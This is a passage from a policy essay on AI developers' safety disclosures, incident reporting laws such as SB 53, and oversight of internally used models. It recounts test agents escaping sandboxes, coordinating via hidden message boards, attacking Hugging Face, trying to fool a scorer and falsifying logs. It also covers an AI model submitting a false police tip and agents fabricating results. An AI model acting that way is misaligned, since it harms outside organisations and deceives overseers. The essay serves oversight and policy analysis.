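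A precise threshold helps outsiders notice when a company doesn't follow it, though it can't force the company to comply. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher for the Midas Project, a watchdog group. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

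Companies also rewrite their frameworks when the commitments start to constrain them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make such promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Kaplan's reason is understandable, but it applies to almost any safety commitment that puts a company at a disadvantage. A promise that a company can drop whenever its rivals haven't made the same one gives the public little protection.

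Anthropic publicly explained why it was loosening its pause commitment, but smaller changes are easier to miss. Zhu compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and checked whether each company's own account of a revision would alert a reader to every material change. Eight revisions came with such an account. Readers could not identify 64% of the material changes in those revisions from the accounts, and 30% of the changes were not mentioned even by general topic. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

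Companies were also less likely to identify weakened commitments than strengthened ones, leaving out 70% of the former and 52% of the latter. Zhu reports that three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Including the 173 new commitments lowers that share to just under half, although a new commitment on one subject doesn't make up for a lost one on another. An AI model did much of the classification, and no second person classified the changes independently. Other models' classifications matched the results fairly well on whether a change mattered, but less well on whether the company had announced it.

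Zhu's study also gives an early indication of how the new laws are working. The justification that California requires for a changed framework does not have to list every changed commitment, and neither does the changelog that the EU's Code of Practice requires. The share of unidentified changes was 60% in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after it. The samples are too small for the rise to mean much, but there is no sign that the law has made changes easier to spot.

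Companies publish some documents late or not at all. xAI finished its framework six months after its own deadline. In February 2026 Google released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when performance improves materially. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, then said that Google had run additional ones and that these confirmed the update was safe to launch. A week later the company released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. If so, the public used the model for a week with no documentation. Outsiders can't check, because only Google knows which model Deep Think was using.

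Training data remains one of the subjects companies disclose least about. None of the 13 companies in Wan and colleagues' index adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. A model trained on the questions may answer them from memory, so without this information readers can't tell how much a good score reflects ability. The public summary of training content that EU law requires might not help, because even an accurate list of sources may not show whether the data included a particular test.

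Other developers fall outside the stricter legal duties. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model with 6 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the American threshold. It still scored 66 in the 2025 transparency index, well above the largest developers, although it had stopped publishing its training computation. A developer's size is therefore a poor guide to its openness. Companies are also especially secretive about training computation, so readers often can't tell whether a model is above the threshold.

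Four of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index had no published framework: DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in China, and Mistral in France. These companies may still have internal rules. Mistral signed the EU's Code, under which companies give their frameworks to the AI Office, so it may have one that the public can't see. Chinese companies answer to different regulators, and the Future of Life Institute gave its experts a guide to Chinese law so they would take this into account. Companies outside the US are also sometimes more forthcoming than American ones. For example, Z.ai answered the institute's survey and xAI didn't.

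### What a reader can check in one report

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November for an AI model called Beam, makes safety claims typical of a system card. Beam's developer rates the risk of losing control of the model as "Limited". The report also describes a test of Beam's ability to carry out cyberattacks, which uses 50 "capture-the-flag" challenges supplied by Irregular, a security-testing company. In each challenge, Beam has to break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Beam types commands on a machine that has standard hacking tools but no internet access.

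A reader can check the developer's reasoning. The developer says it worries about a severe attack on critical infrastructure and a broader shift in the balance between attackers and defenders. It considers the challenges a meaningful proxy for how much a model could help an attacker, because Beam has to solve them from start to finish by itself. The proxy is reasonable for breaking into a single machine, but less convincing for an attack on a power grid, where the attacker faces live defenders and unfamiliar equipment. It also reveals little about what happens when thousands of people use the model at once. A reader can also calculate that, with 50 challenges, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points in either direction, so modest differences between models could easily be due to chance.

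An assessor would need access to the challenges and the logs to check the score. She could confirm that the developer tested the same version of Beam that it released, count how many attempts the model had at each challenge, and see whether the machines were isolated. She could also look for signs that Beam had refused to attack, since a refusal and a failure can produce the same score. Irregular's name lends the test some credibility, but supplying the challenges does not mean that Irregular vouches for the result.

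The rating for loss of control rests on the claim that Beam shows "no material erosion of monitorability, evaluability, or controllability", meaning that people can still follow what the model does, test it properly and direct it as well as before. Nobody outside the company can fully check this claim. An assessor could examine parts of it, for example by checking whether Beam behaves differently when it appears to recognise a test. But the claim also covers situations that nobody has tried, and a model that was good at hiding its behaviour might pass every check, so the developer can't be certain either. An assessor could verify the narrower claim that the company looked for erosion in certain specified ways and found none.

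### Does more disclosure only produce more paperwork?

Critics of disclosure argue that companies will learn to produce the right documents without becoming any safer, which the research literature calls "safetywashing". *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as creating an appearance of safety by disclosing information or meeting formal metrics that don't meaningfully improve safety. Scorecards can make this worse. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), the paper behind the collection of test results, warns that developers may present a high score for complete reporting as evidence of good testing, even though a thoroughly documented evaluation can still be badly designed.

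The critics' best example is Anthropic's two sets of rules. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher argues that the legally binding framework is much thinner and so easy to comply with that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance. Zhu adds that Anthropic has withdrawn the framework's three earlier versions, so readers can't check the company's list of changes against them.

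Strict promises can also distort the evidence. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. Still, the same people wrote the rules, measured the danger and stood to lose if they found it. Disclosure alone does little to fix that conflict of interest. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy group's critique, points out that Governor Newsom himself said SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

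Supporters of reporting standards reply that the problem is letting each company choose what to report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a 28-item checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. It includes the number of questions, an example question, the techniques used to get the model's best performance, and how well human experts did. It also covers which results would have changed the company's conclusion and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. When every developer fills in the same checklist, readers can compare models and notice omissions they would miss in a fluent report.

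There is decent evidence that this would make reports more informative. The o3 case shows that a single detail about a test's format can change what a reader should conclude. It also seems feasible, since at least one of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in their comparison. None described concretely what would have proved the company's conclusions wrong, which is perhaps the most valuable item on the list. The three researchers had helped write the standard they were applying, but they asked the companies' safety teams to comment on the assessments before finalising them.

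Governments have begun to publish similar advice. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test and document its data, metrics and procedures. It belongs to a series with contributions from the EU's AI Office and from institutes in France and Singapore. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes a common template for reporting risks that arise inside the companies. The state laws let developers decide most of the contents of these reports. For frameworks, Zhu wants companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy showing all edits would meet most of this request with little effort. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the one that dropped the pause.

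Reporting standards also avoid the objection that prescriptive safety rules would soon be out of date. These standards let each company choose its safety practices and only require it to describe them in a form others can use.

The critics are more persuasive about promises than about test results. A company that fills in every line of a checklist tells readers something about its model, but no reporting standard can make a company promise more. A company could report, precisely and truthfully, that it intends to do very little. STREAM also covers only one kind of test in one area of risk. It leaves out trials that measure how much a model helps real people with a dangerous task. The future edition covering cyberattacks or loss of control would have to deal with claims as hard to pin down as Beam's.

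Some details are too dangerous to publish. In their comparison, Reed and colleagues gave a developer credit for an item it had withheld on security grounds if a third party had attested to it. The value of that credit depends on how much the developer let the third party see.

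## How do outsiders learn of incidents, and who investigates them?

An incident can show whether a developer's safety claims are true, if outsiders hear about it. In 2026 they usually heard from an organisation that AI agents had attacked, from journalists, or from a developer that chose to disclose it. The best-documented case is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

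### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It used a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, a sealed computing environment that should have kept it off the internet and away from the other agents. For the test, the company had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

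Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness cannot be exploited in roughly 30–40% of ExploitGym's programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found a way to leave messages for one another. According to the report of the only outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers.

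Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring software worked, rather than to steal the test answers, as early accounts had said. The agents believed that the software would check how they had obtained their results and fail those that had cheated, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its testing, KQED reported. OpenAI discovered that it was responsible at least a week after the agents first misbehaved, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI explained its part in it on 21 July. OpenAI later said the agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms.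 In August, it told the Black Hat security conference that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and had continued to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

The public therefore first learned of the attack from the victim, Hugging Face, a technology company with staff who watch for intruders. A school or a small charity might not have noticed the attack.

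### Incidents that surfaced late

Less noticeable incidents took longer to come out. In July a smaller Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The company called the impact minimal, and the tip had ended up in spam. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They could hardly have traced the tip to Claude, because a false tip from an AI model looks much like one from a person and only Anthropic had the logs that connected the two.

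Journalists uncovered at least one case. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, autonomous agents hijacked a German website in May, and Reuters linked the incident to OpenAI, which had not disclosed it. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

Outside assessors found out about many more incidents by asking. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, for which four developers shared confidential information, documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from sandboxes or gave themselves extra permissions, and others fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done. Nobody can turn that number into a rate, because it depends on what the companies noticed and chose to share. The report does show that the attack on Hugging Face had precedents, and that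 developers knew of many incidents that had never been reported in the news.

### Why California's law required no report

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, as Mission Local recounts. Developers must report only critical safety incidents. In the text reproduced by AGORA, that term covers four kinds of event:

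- somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, subject to further conditions

The provisions on weights and loss of control do not apply because the attack caused no known physical injury. The catastrophic-risk provision covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision. The attack fits that description well, but the damage fell far short of the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion.

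The remaining condition is deception, which requires that the model used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) went through the conditions in July and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. At the time, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. A month later, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that some had falsified them on a small scale. This makes the case for deception stronger than it looked in July. However, the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and a lawyer could argue that a scorer is not a form of monitoring.

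The deception must also occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Mission Local and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) both summarise this as excluding anything that happens in an evaluation, but the statute excludes deception only when the evaluation was designed to elicit it. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking of a chosen target in a closed environment, so OpenAI probably couldn't have relied on this exception.

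The hardest condition to meet is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases its potential for harm, and that an attack that does little financial damage falls far short of mass casualties. One could reply that hundreds of agents organising an attack nobody ordered is the sort of evidence legislators had in mind. Both readings are reasonable because the law doesn't define how large an increase must be to count as "material".

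Snow's answer was therefore defensible, but he gave it 16 days before the evidence of falsified records became public. Arnold and Llerena identify the underlying flaw, which is that a company has to know whether its model was deceptive, and what that implies about the risk of catastrophe, before it knows whether it must report. A report should help officials answer those questions.

The legislature chose this narrow scope deliberately. Amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. A developer therefore doesn't have to report the theft of its most dangerous model unless someone gets hurt. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the limits, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

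The state would have learned little even from a mandatory report. The reporting form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Hugging Face could have filed a report too, since SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident, but the office has to review only developers' reports. Because the reports are secret, outsiders can't tell whether companies are filing them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

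### The definitions in Illinois and Europe

Illinois's law was not yet in force in July, but it would have led to the same result. The act published by the Illinois General Assembly sets a shorter deadline than California's but defines a critical safety incident in the same words, so it covers the same kinds of incident. The state's first summary of incidents isn't due until 2029.

The European definition is much broader and does not require 50 victims. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death, a breach of fundamental rights law, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights.

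| Event | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| **A thief copies a model's weights; nobody is hurt** | No report | Report within 5 days |
| **A model breaks into another company's computers; nobody is hurt** | Report only if the damage is catastrophic or the deception conditions apply | Report within 5 days if the breach is serious |
| **A user dies after following a chatbot's medical advice** | No report unless the developer had lost control of the model | Report within 10 days if the advice led to the death |

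The attack on Hugging Face looks like a serious breach under the Code, but the European rules may not have applied to the main model involved. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the Act regulates models on the European market. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, so the company would have struggled to argue that the incident was entirely outside the Act. But the European Commission could not yet fine anyone in July.

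Arnold and Llerena suggest that American officials could benefit from the European reports. The Act lets the Commission share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. It would be odd for the US government to learn about an accident in its own country from the Commission, but this would need no new American law.

### Widening the duty to report

Arnold and Llerena want reporting to depend on how much the government or the public could learn from an event. Loss of control and theft of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. Unexpected behaviour that reveals advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking would also count, as would failures of a company's safety measures. Regulators would need the power to adjust the list as they learned which events mattered.

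A broader duty to report incidents could overwhelm a state agency with trivial reports and leave companies' engineers filling in forms during an emergency. Arnold and Llerena answer that existing reports are so short that a broader duty would add little work. A company could send a simple notice at first and the details once it had dealt with the problem, and it could combine minor events in periodic reports. They also warn that a duty triggered by a company's own risk assessments encourages it to do fewer of them, unless the law sets a minimum. Their case is persuasive for short notices, but the detailed accounts they also want would take more work, and officials would have to choose which incidents deserved them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list this sorting of incident reports among California's important early choices.

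OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That description closely matches the Hugging Face attack, but it probably wouldn't cover the false tip in Philadelphia, which exposed no confidential information. Monitoring would also help outsiders only if the company had to tell someone what it found.

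In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote that bill and SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed the vetoed bill would have covered the attack.

### Three investigators and six days

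On 29 July, OpenAI agreed on terms for an outside investigation. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who worked under a contract with METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. Their first draft raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and the company invited them back for two days in early August and two more in the middle of the month. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the evidence.

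The investigators could address seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question.

The evidence improved a good deal between visits. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. These showed how the attack worked but not how typical the attackers were. On the last visit OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, found by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. Some were repeats, so the investigators had seen about 1,300 in all. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for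 the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the board's activity.

Three people couldn't read all of this in six days, because a single transcript often ran to millions of words and word fragments. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. It made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

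The investigators could not run the unreleased model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems, although they could request more data and often received it. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It cut the number of verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning from more than 100 in the private version to 30, and removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. As in its earlier report on four companies, METR stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

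### What the investigation could and could not settle

Critics objected mainly to the scope. The investigation covered events from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen unauthorised message boards in May and its own systems remained compromised after 13 July. The terms also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the company's response. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local it was still unclear "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". He thought the investigators had done a good job but had hardly touched on OpenAI's failures as an organisation. Goyal and colleagues cite the same restrictions as evidence that nobody has settled how much authority an outside auditor should have.

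The investigators describe the access as successful within these limits. OpenAI shared unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still under way, answered questions during a busy period, and let them use its models at a higher rate. Without that help, they say, they could not have examined so much material in the time they had. They also corrected the public account of the agents' motives, which a summary by OpenAI alone might not have done as convincingly.

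METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues write that they were aware of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This influenced their judgement calls when they drafted and edited the report and negotiated redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Their admission is a reason to be careful about the report's tone and emphasis, which such pressure would most easily affect. It is less reason to doubt the counts of agents and messages, and the report includes plenty that embarrasses OpenAI.

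The investigation is the best available evidence of how the agents behaved. It provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI was careless, because the company didn't agree to let anyone look into that. Later embedded evaluations gave assessors more time inside companies, but companies still had to invite them.

Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records, with little success, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation. On 16 November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages and make its executives testify, so it may establish what OpenAI knew in May. But lawsuits are slow, and a settlement can end one before most of the evidence becomes public. A court can also decide who is liable without finding out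 why the models behaved as they did.

### METR's proposal for investigating causes

METR proposed a fuller kind of investigation on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary, companies would keep systematic records of incidents in which agents acted against people's intentions, and would investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. They would establish what the agents did and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, then look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the developer's planned remedy would work.

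Investigators would need to run the models themselves to see whether the behaviour recurred in similar situations. They would interview staff, read complete transcripts, and use software to search the training data for earlier examples of the same conduct. Ideally they would also run ablation tests, in which researchers train a model without part of the data and see whether it still misbehaves. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with a narrower one first to establish the basic facts.

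The difference between this plan and the August investigation matters because experts disagree about the cause. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling the agents "rogue". She attributed their behaviour to faulty rewards on a task that people had given them, along with the access to carry it out, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. If she is right, better tests and sandboxes might prevent most such incidents. But if training made the models more willing to break rules in general, they could misbehave on ordinary work too. Transcripts from one week can't distinguish these explanations well, and the agreed terms didn't allow the experiments on the model and its training data that could.

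### An international registry

In October 2026 about 400 scientists signed a letter asking for an international registry of AI incidents. Existing public collections, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, rely largely on news reports, so they can record an event like the false tip in Philadelphia only after the company has disclosed it. A registry that received reports from developers could show that agents from several companies were making the same kind of escape, even if each company considered its own case a fluke.

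The value of a shared international incident database would depend on what companies had to report. If each country applied its own definition, the American entries would mostly be disasters and the European ones would include many lesser events, so the totals would mean little. Countries would also have to agree on who could read the entries, because a detailed account of how an agent broke out of a sandbox would help attackers as well as developers trying to fix their own sandboxes.

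### What aviation can teach

Air-accident investigators have legal powers that METR and Redwood lacked. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can enter an accident site, inspect records and equipment, and subpoena documents and witnesses. Airlines must preserve the wreckage and the flight recorders. Manufacturers take part because they know the aircraft best, but the NTSB decides what to examine and writes the report. The NTSB can also publish legally protected trade secrets when safety requires it, after hearing the company's objections, whereas OpenAI had the final say on redactions in its own case.

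A legislature could apply these powers to AI incidents with few changes. It could also copy the aviation rules on what to report. American aircraft operators must notify the NTSB immediately of certain failures, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control malfunction, even if no one is hurt. A similar list for AI might include an agent's escape from a test environment and its unauthorised access to someone else's computers. A company could tell at once whether such an event had happened, without first deciding what it implied about catastrophic risk.

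The NTSB also usefully keeps investigation separate from punishment. It looks for causes and recommends improvements, while a different agency regulates the airlines. Litigants can't use its conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages, although they can use the facts it gathers. An AI investigator with the same arrangement could question engineers who might otherwise say little on their lawyers' advice. California's suit could continue, since the state could still obtain the facts and prove its own case.

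AI incidents are in one respect easier to investigate than plane crashes, because they can be repeated. Researchers can run a preserved model thousands of times and change one condition at a time. They can't do this if the developer withholds the model, as OpenAI did, so a rule requiring developers to preserve evidence would also have to give researchers the right to use it.

Other features of aviation carry over less well to AI. A plane crash is hard to overlook, whereas Anthropic took about two months to detect and report a false tip that its own model had sent to the police. Legal powers don't help an investigator if nobody has noticed the incident. Aircraft also carry standard recorders built to survive a crash, while each AI company keeps logs in its own way, and AI agents may be able to tamper with those logs.

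Air investigators can usually draw on decades of knowledge about how engines and wings fail, but researchers have no comparably reliable way to trace an AI system's behaviour to a particular part of its training. A full NTSB investigation often takes a year or more. That is acceptable when the same type of aircraft will fly for decades, but an AI developer may have replaced the model by then. METR's idea of a quick factual report followed by a deeper inquiry suits AI better. Air investigators already do something similar, normally issuing a preliminary report within about a month.

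Deciding which country should investigate is also harder for AI incidents. Under international aviation rules, the country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered can take part. An AI agent may run on a computer in one country, belong to a company in another and damage a website in a third. The hijacked German site could easily have been such a case.

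Aviation's confidential reporting of near misses would be the hardest part to copy. Pilots and controllers can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. The regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly. This works partly because there are so many pilots. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a reader could often guess which company an anonymous report came from.

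## How can outsiders see AI that is used only inside the companies?

Most public disclosure duties in the American laws begin when a developer gives a model to someone outside the company. Until then, the developer can use the model internally for months, possibly to help build its successor, without publishing anything about it.

Developers have held back strong models for years, often for ordinary business reasons. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounts a December 2024 report by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that Anthropic had trained a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus but, instead of releasing it, used it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score that model's answers. OpenAI reportedly did much the same with a model called Orion. Large models cost more to run, so a company that can transfer most of a large model's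 abilities to a cheaper one has little reason to sell the original. If a law had required developers to report on a model only when they released it, Anthropic would have had to report on Sonnet but not on the Opus model that helped train it.

Unreleased models can also harm outsiders directly, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. But release-based rules are least suited to models used internally for AI research. If a model speeds up work on its successor, the report published at its release describes a stage the company has already passed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI has already made "meaningful design contributions" to the company's most recent models. He thinks 2027 could conceivably bring a rush of AI discoveries about pre-training. METR staff track such abilities from outside, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn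 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Their evidence comes from public models, so it can't show how far ahead the internal ones are.

### California's confidential summaries

SB 53 fills part of this gap by requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks they have assessed in their own use of their models. The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, doesn't list what a summary must contain. One company could describe which models its staff use, what those models may do without approval and what has gone wrong, while another could write a paragraph stating that it found no catastrophic risk. A company that made no assessment would arguably have nothing to send, although its published framework must explain how it assesses internal use.

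A developer can switch from the usual three-month schedule to another reasonable one by telling the office, but even three months is slow. Suppose the developer Alder files at the end of each quarter. Its engineers start using its model Birch in June, and Alder finishes assessing the risk in July. California receives the summary on 30 September, two weeks after Birch goes on sale.

Companies upload the summaries to a secure portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Only staff with a specific need to know may read them. The law requires the office to review developers' incident reports but not the summaries. It also expressly lets officials share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that permission does not cover the summaries. The office's annual report covers only incidents,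 so the public learns nothing from the summaries, not even how many companies have filed one.

A late amendment to the bill removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosures and replaced them with the confidential summaries, according to the California Legislature's September 2025 analysis. Three industry groups still objected that quarterly reports were unnecessary and that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal them.

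The public can read what a company's framework promises about internal use, but that may be very little. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, recounts a complaint by Nathan Calvin of Encode AI that the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the law has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Journalists and users can't try out a model that is used only inside the company, so the state would depend mostly on employees to report a broken promise about its use.

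The computing threshold may exclude some internal models. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on figures the company published in December. If Anthropic counts computing the way the law does, those models aren't frontier models under SB 53. An equally capable internal model could also fall below the threshold, so the duty to send summaries would not apply to it.

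### A quarterly report on automated research

In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that AI developers send the federal government a confidential report every quarter on how far they had automated their own research. They would also have to report any material change within four business days of discovering it. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* bases this timetable on American securities law, under which listed companies file quarterly reports and announce major events between them. The requirement would apply to companies that had trained or begun training a model using at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because the threshold is based on spending instead of revenue, it would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers.

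ARI gives three reasons for singling out this use of AI. Automated research could speed up progress in every other dangerous area, including biology and hacking, until safety standards fall behind. Human supervision also shrinks as automation grows, so the best time to start collecting data is early. Finally, experts disagree about whether AI that improves AI will lead to runaway acceleration or stall, and the companies holding the evidence that could settle the question have a motive to keep it private. Apollo Research has also called for reports to government on how much of the research process is automated, according to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues include AI that fully automates its own development among the problems California still has to address.

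A company would face penalties for knowingly lying in its reports or failing to keep the required records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone. The regulator could inspect the underlying records. The public would get summaries of the reports' section on safety, evaluation and oversight, plus an annual report that combined the companies' data.

The four-day rule would work only if "material change" were clearly defined. SB 53's incident rules already have this problem, because they leave companies to judge for themselves what is "material". A regulator could avoid it by setting a number. For example, a change could count as material if the share of research computing that AI agents use on their own has risen by ten percentage points since the last report.

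### What an auditor could count

The share of code that AI writes is probably the easiest figure to obtain, since a company's software records can show who or what made each change. But it is a poor guide to who does the research. A routine program counts as the AI's work even if an engineer dictated it in detail, while a one-line change that makes training much faster doesn't count if the AI suggested it and an engineer typed it in.

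Experiments are closer to the research, but harder to count. Calvin cites a figure that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. An auditor checking such a figure would need to know how the company defines a task and what it means to lead one. A ten-minute test and a six-week training run might each count as one task, and a company could change the percentage by splitting large projects into small ones.

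ARI prefers to measure the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work, because data centres keep records of every job. It would accept companies' own estimates, such as the hours of human research that AI replaced, only as a supplement. But someone still has to decide which jobs count as autonomous. Suppose Alder's agents use 1% of its chips to design a new training method, a manager approves it, and the resulting training run takes up 60%. Alder could report that autonomous work used 1% of its computing power or 61%, depending on whether it counts the training run as autonomous.

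Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, face a similar problem. They want to limit the computing that companies spend on improving AI, and they expect companies to relabel work to escape the limit. They propose counting doubtful cases as capability work and ignoring activities that need little computing. The first rule would also suit ARI's reports, but the second would be risky there, because an idea that takes little computing to find can matter a great deal. Pachocki points out that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years, and an AI might find one with very few chips.

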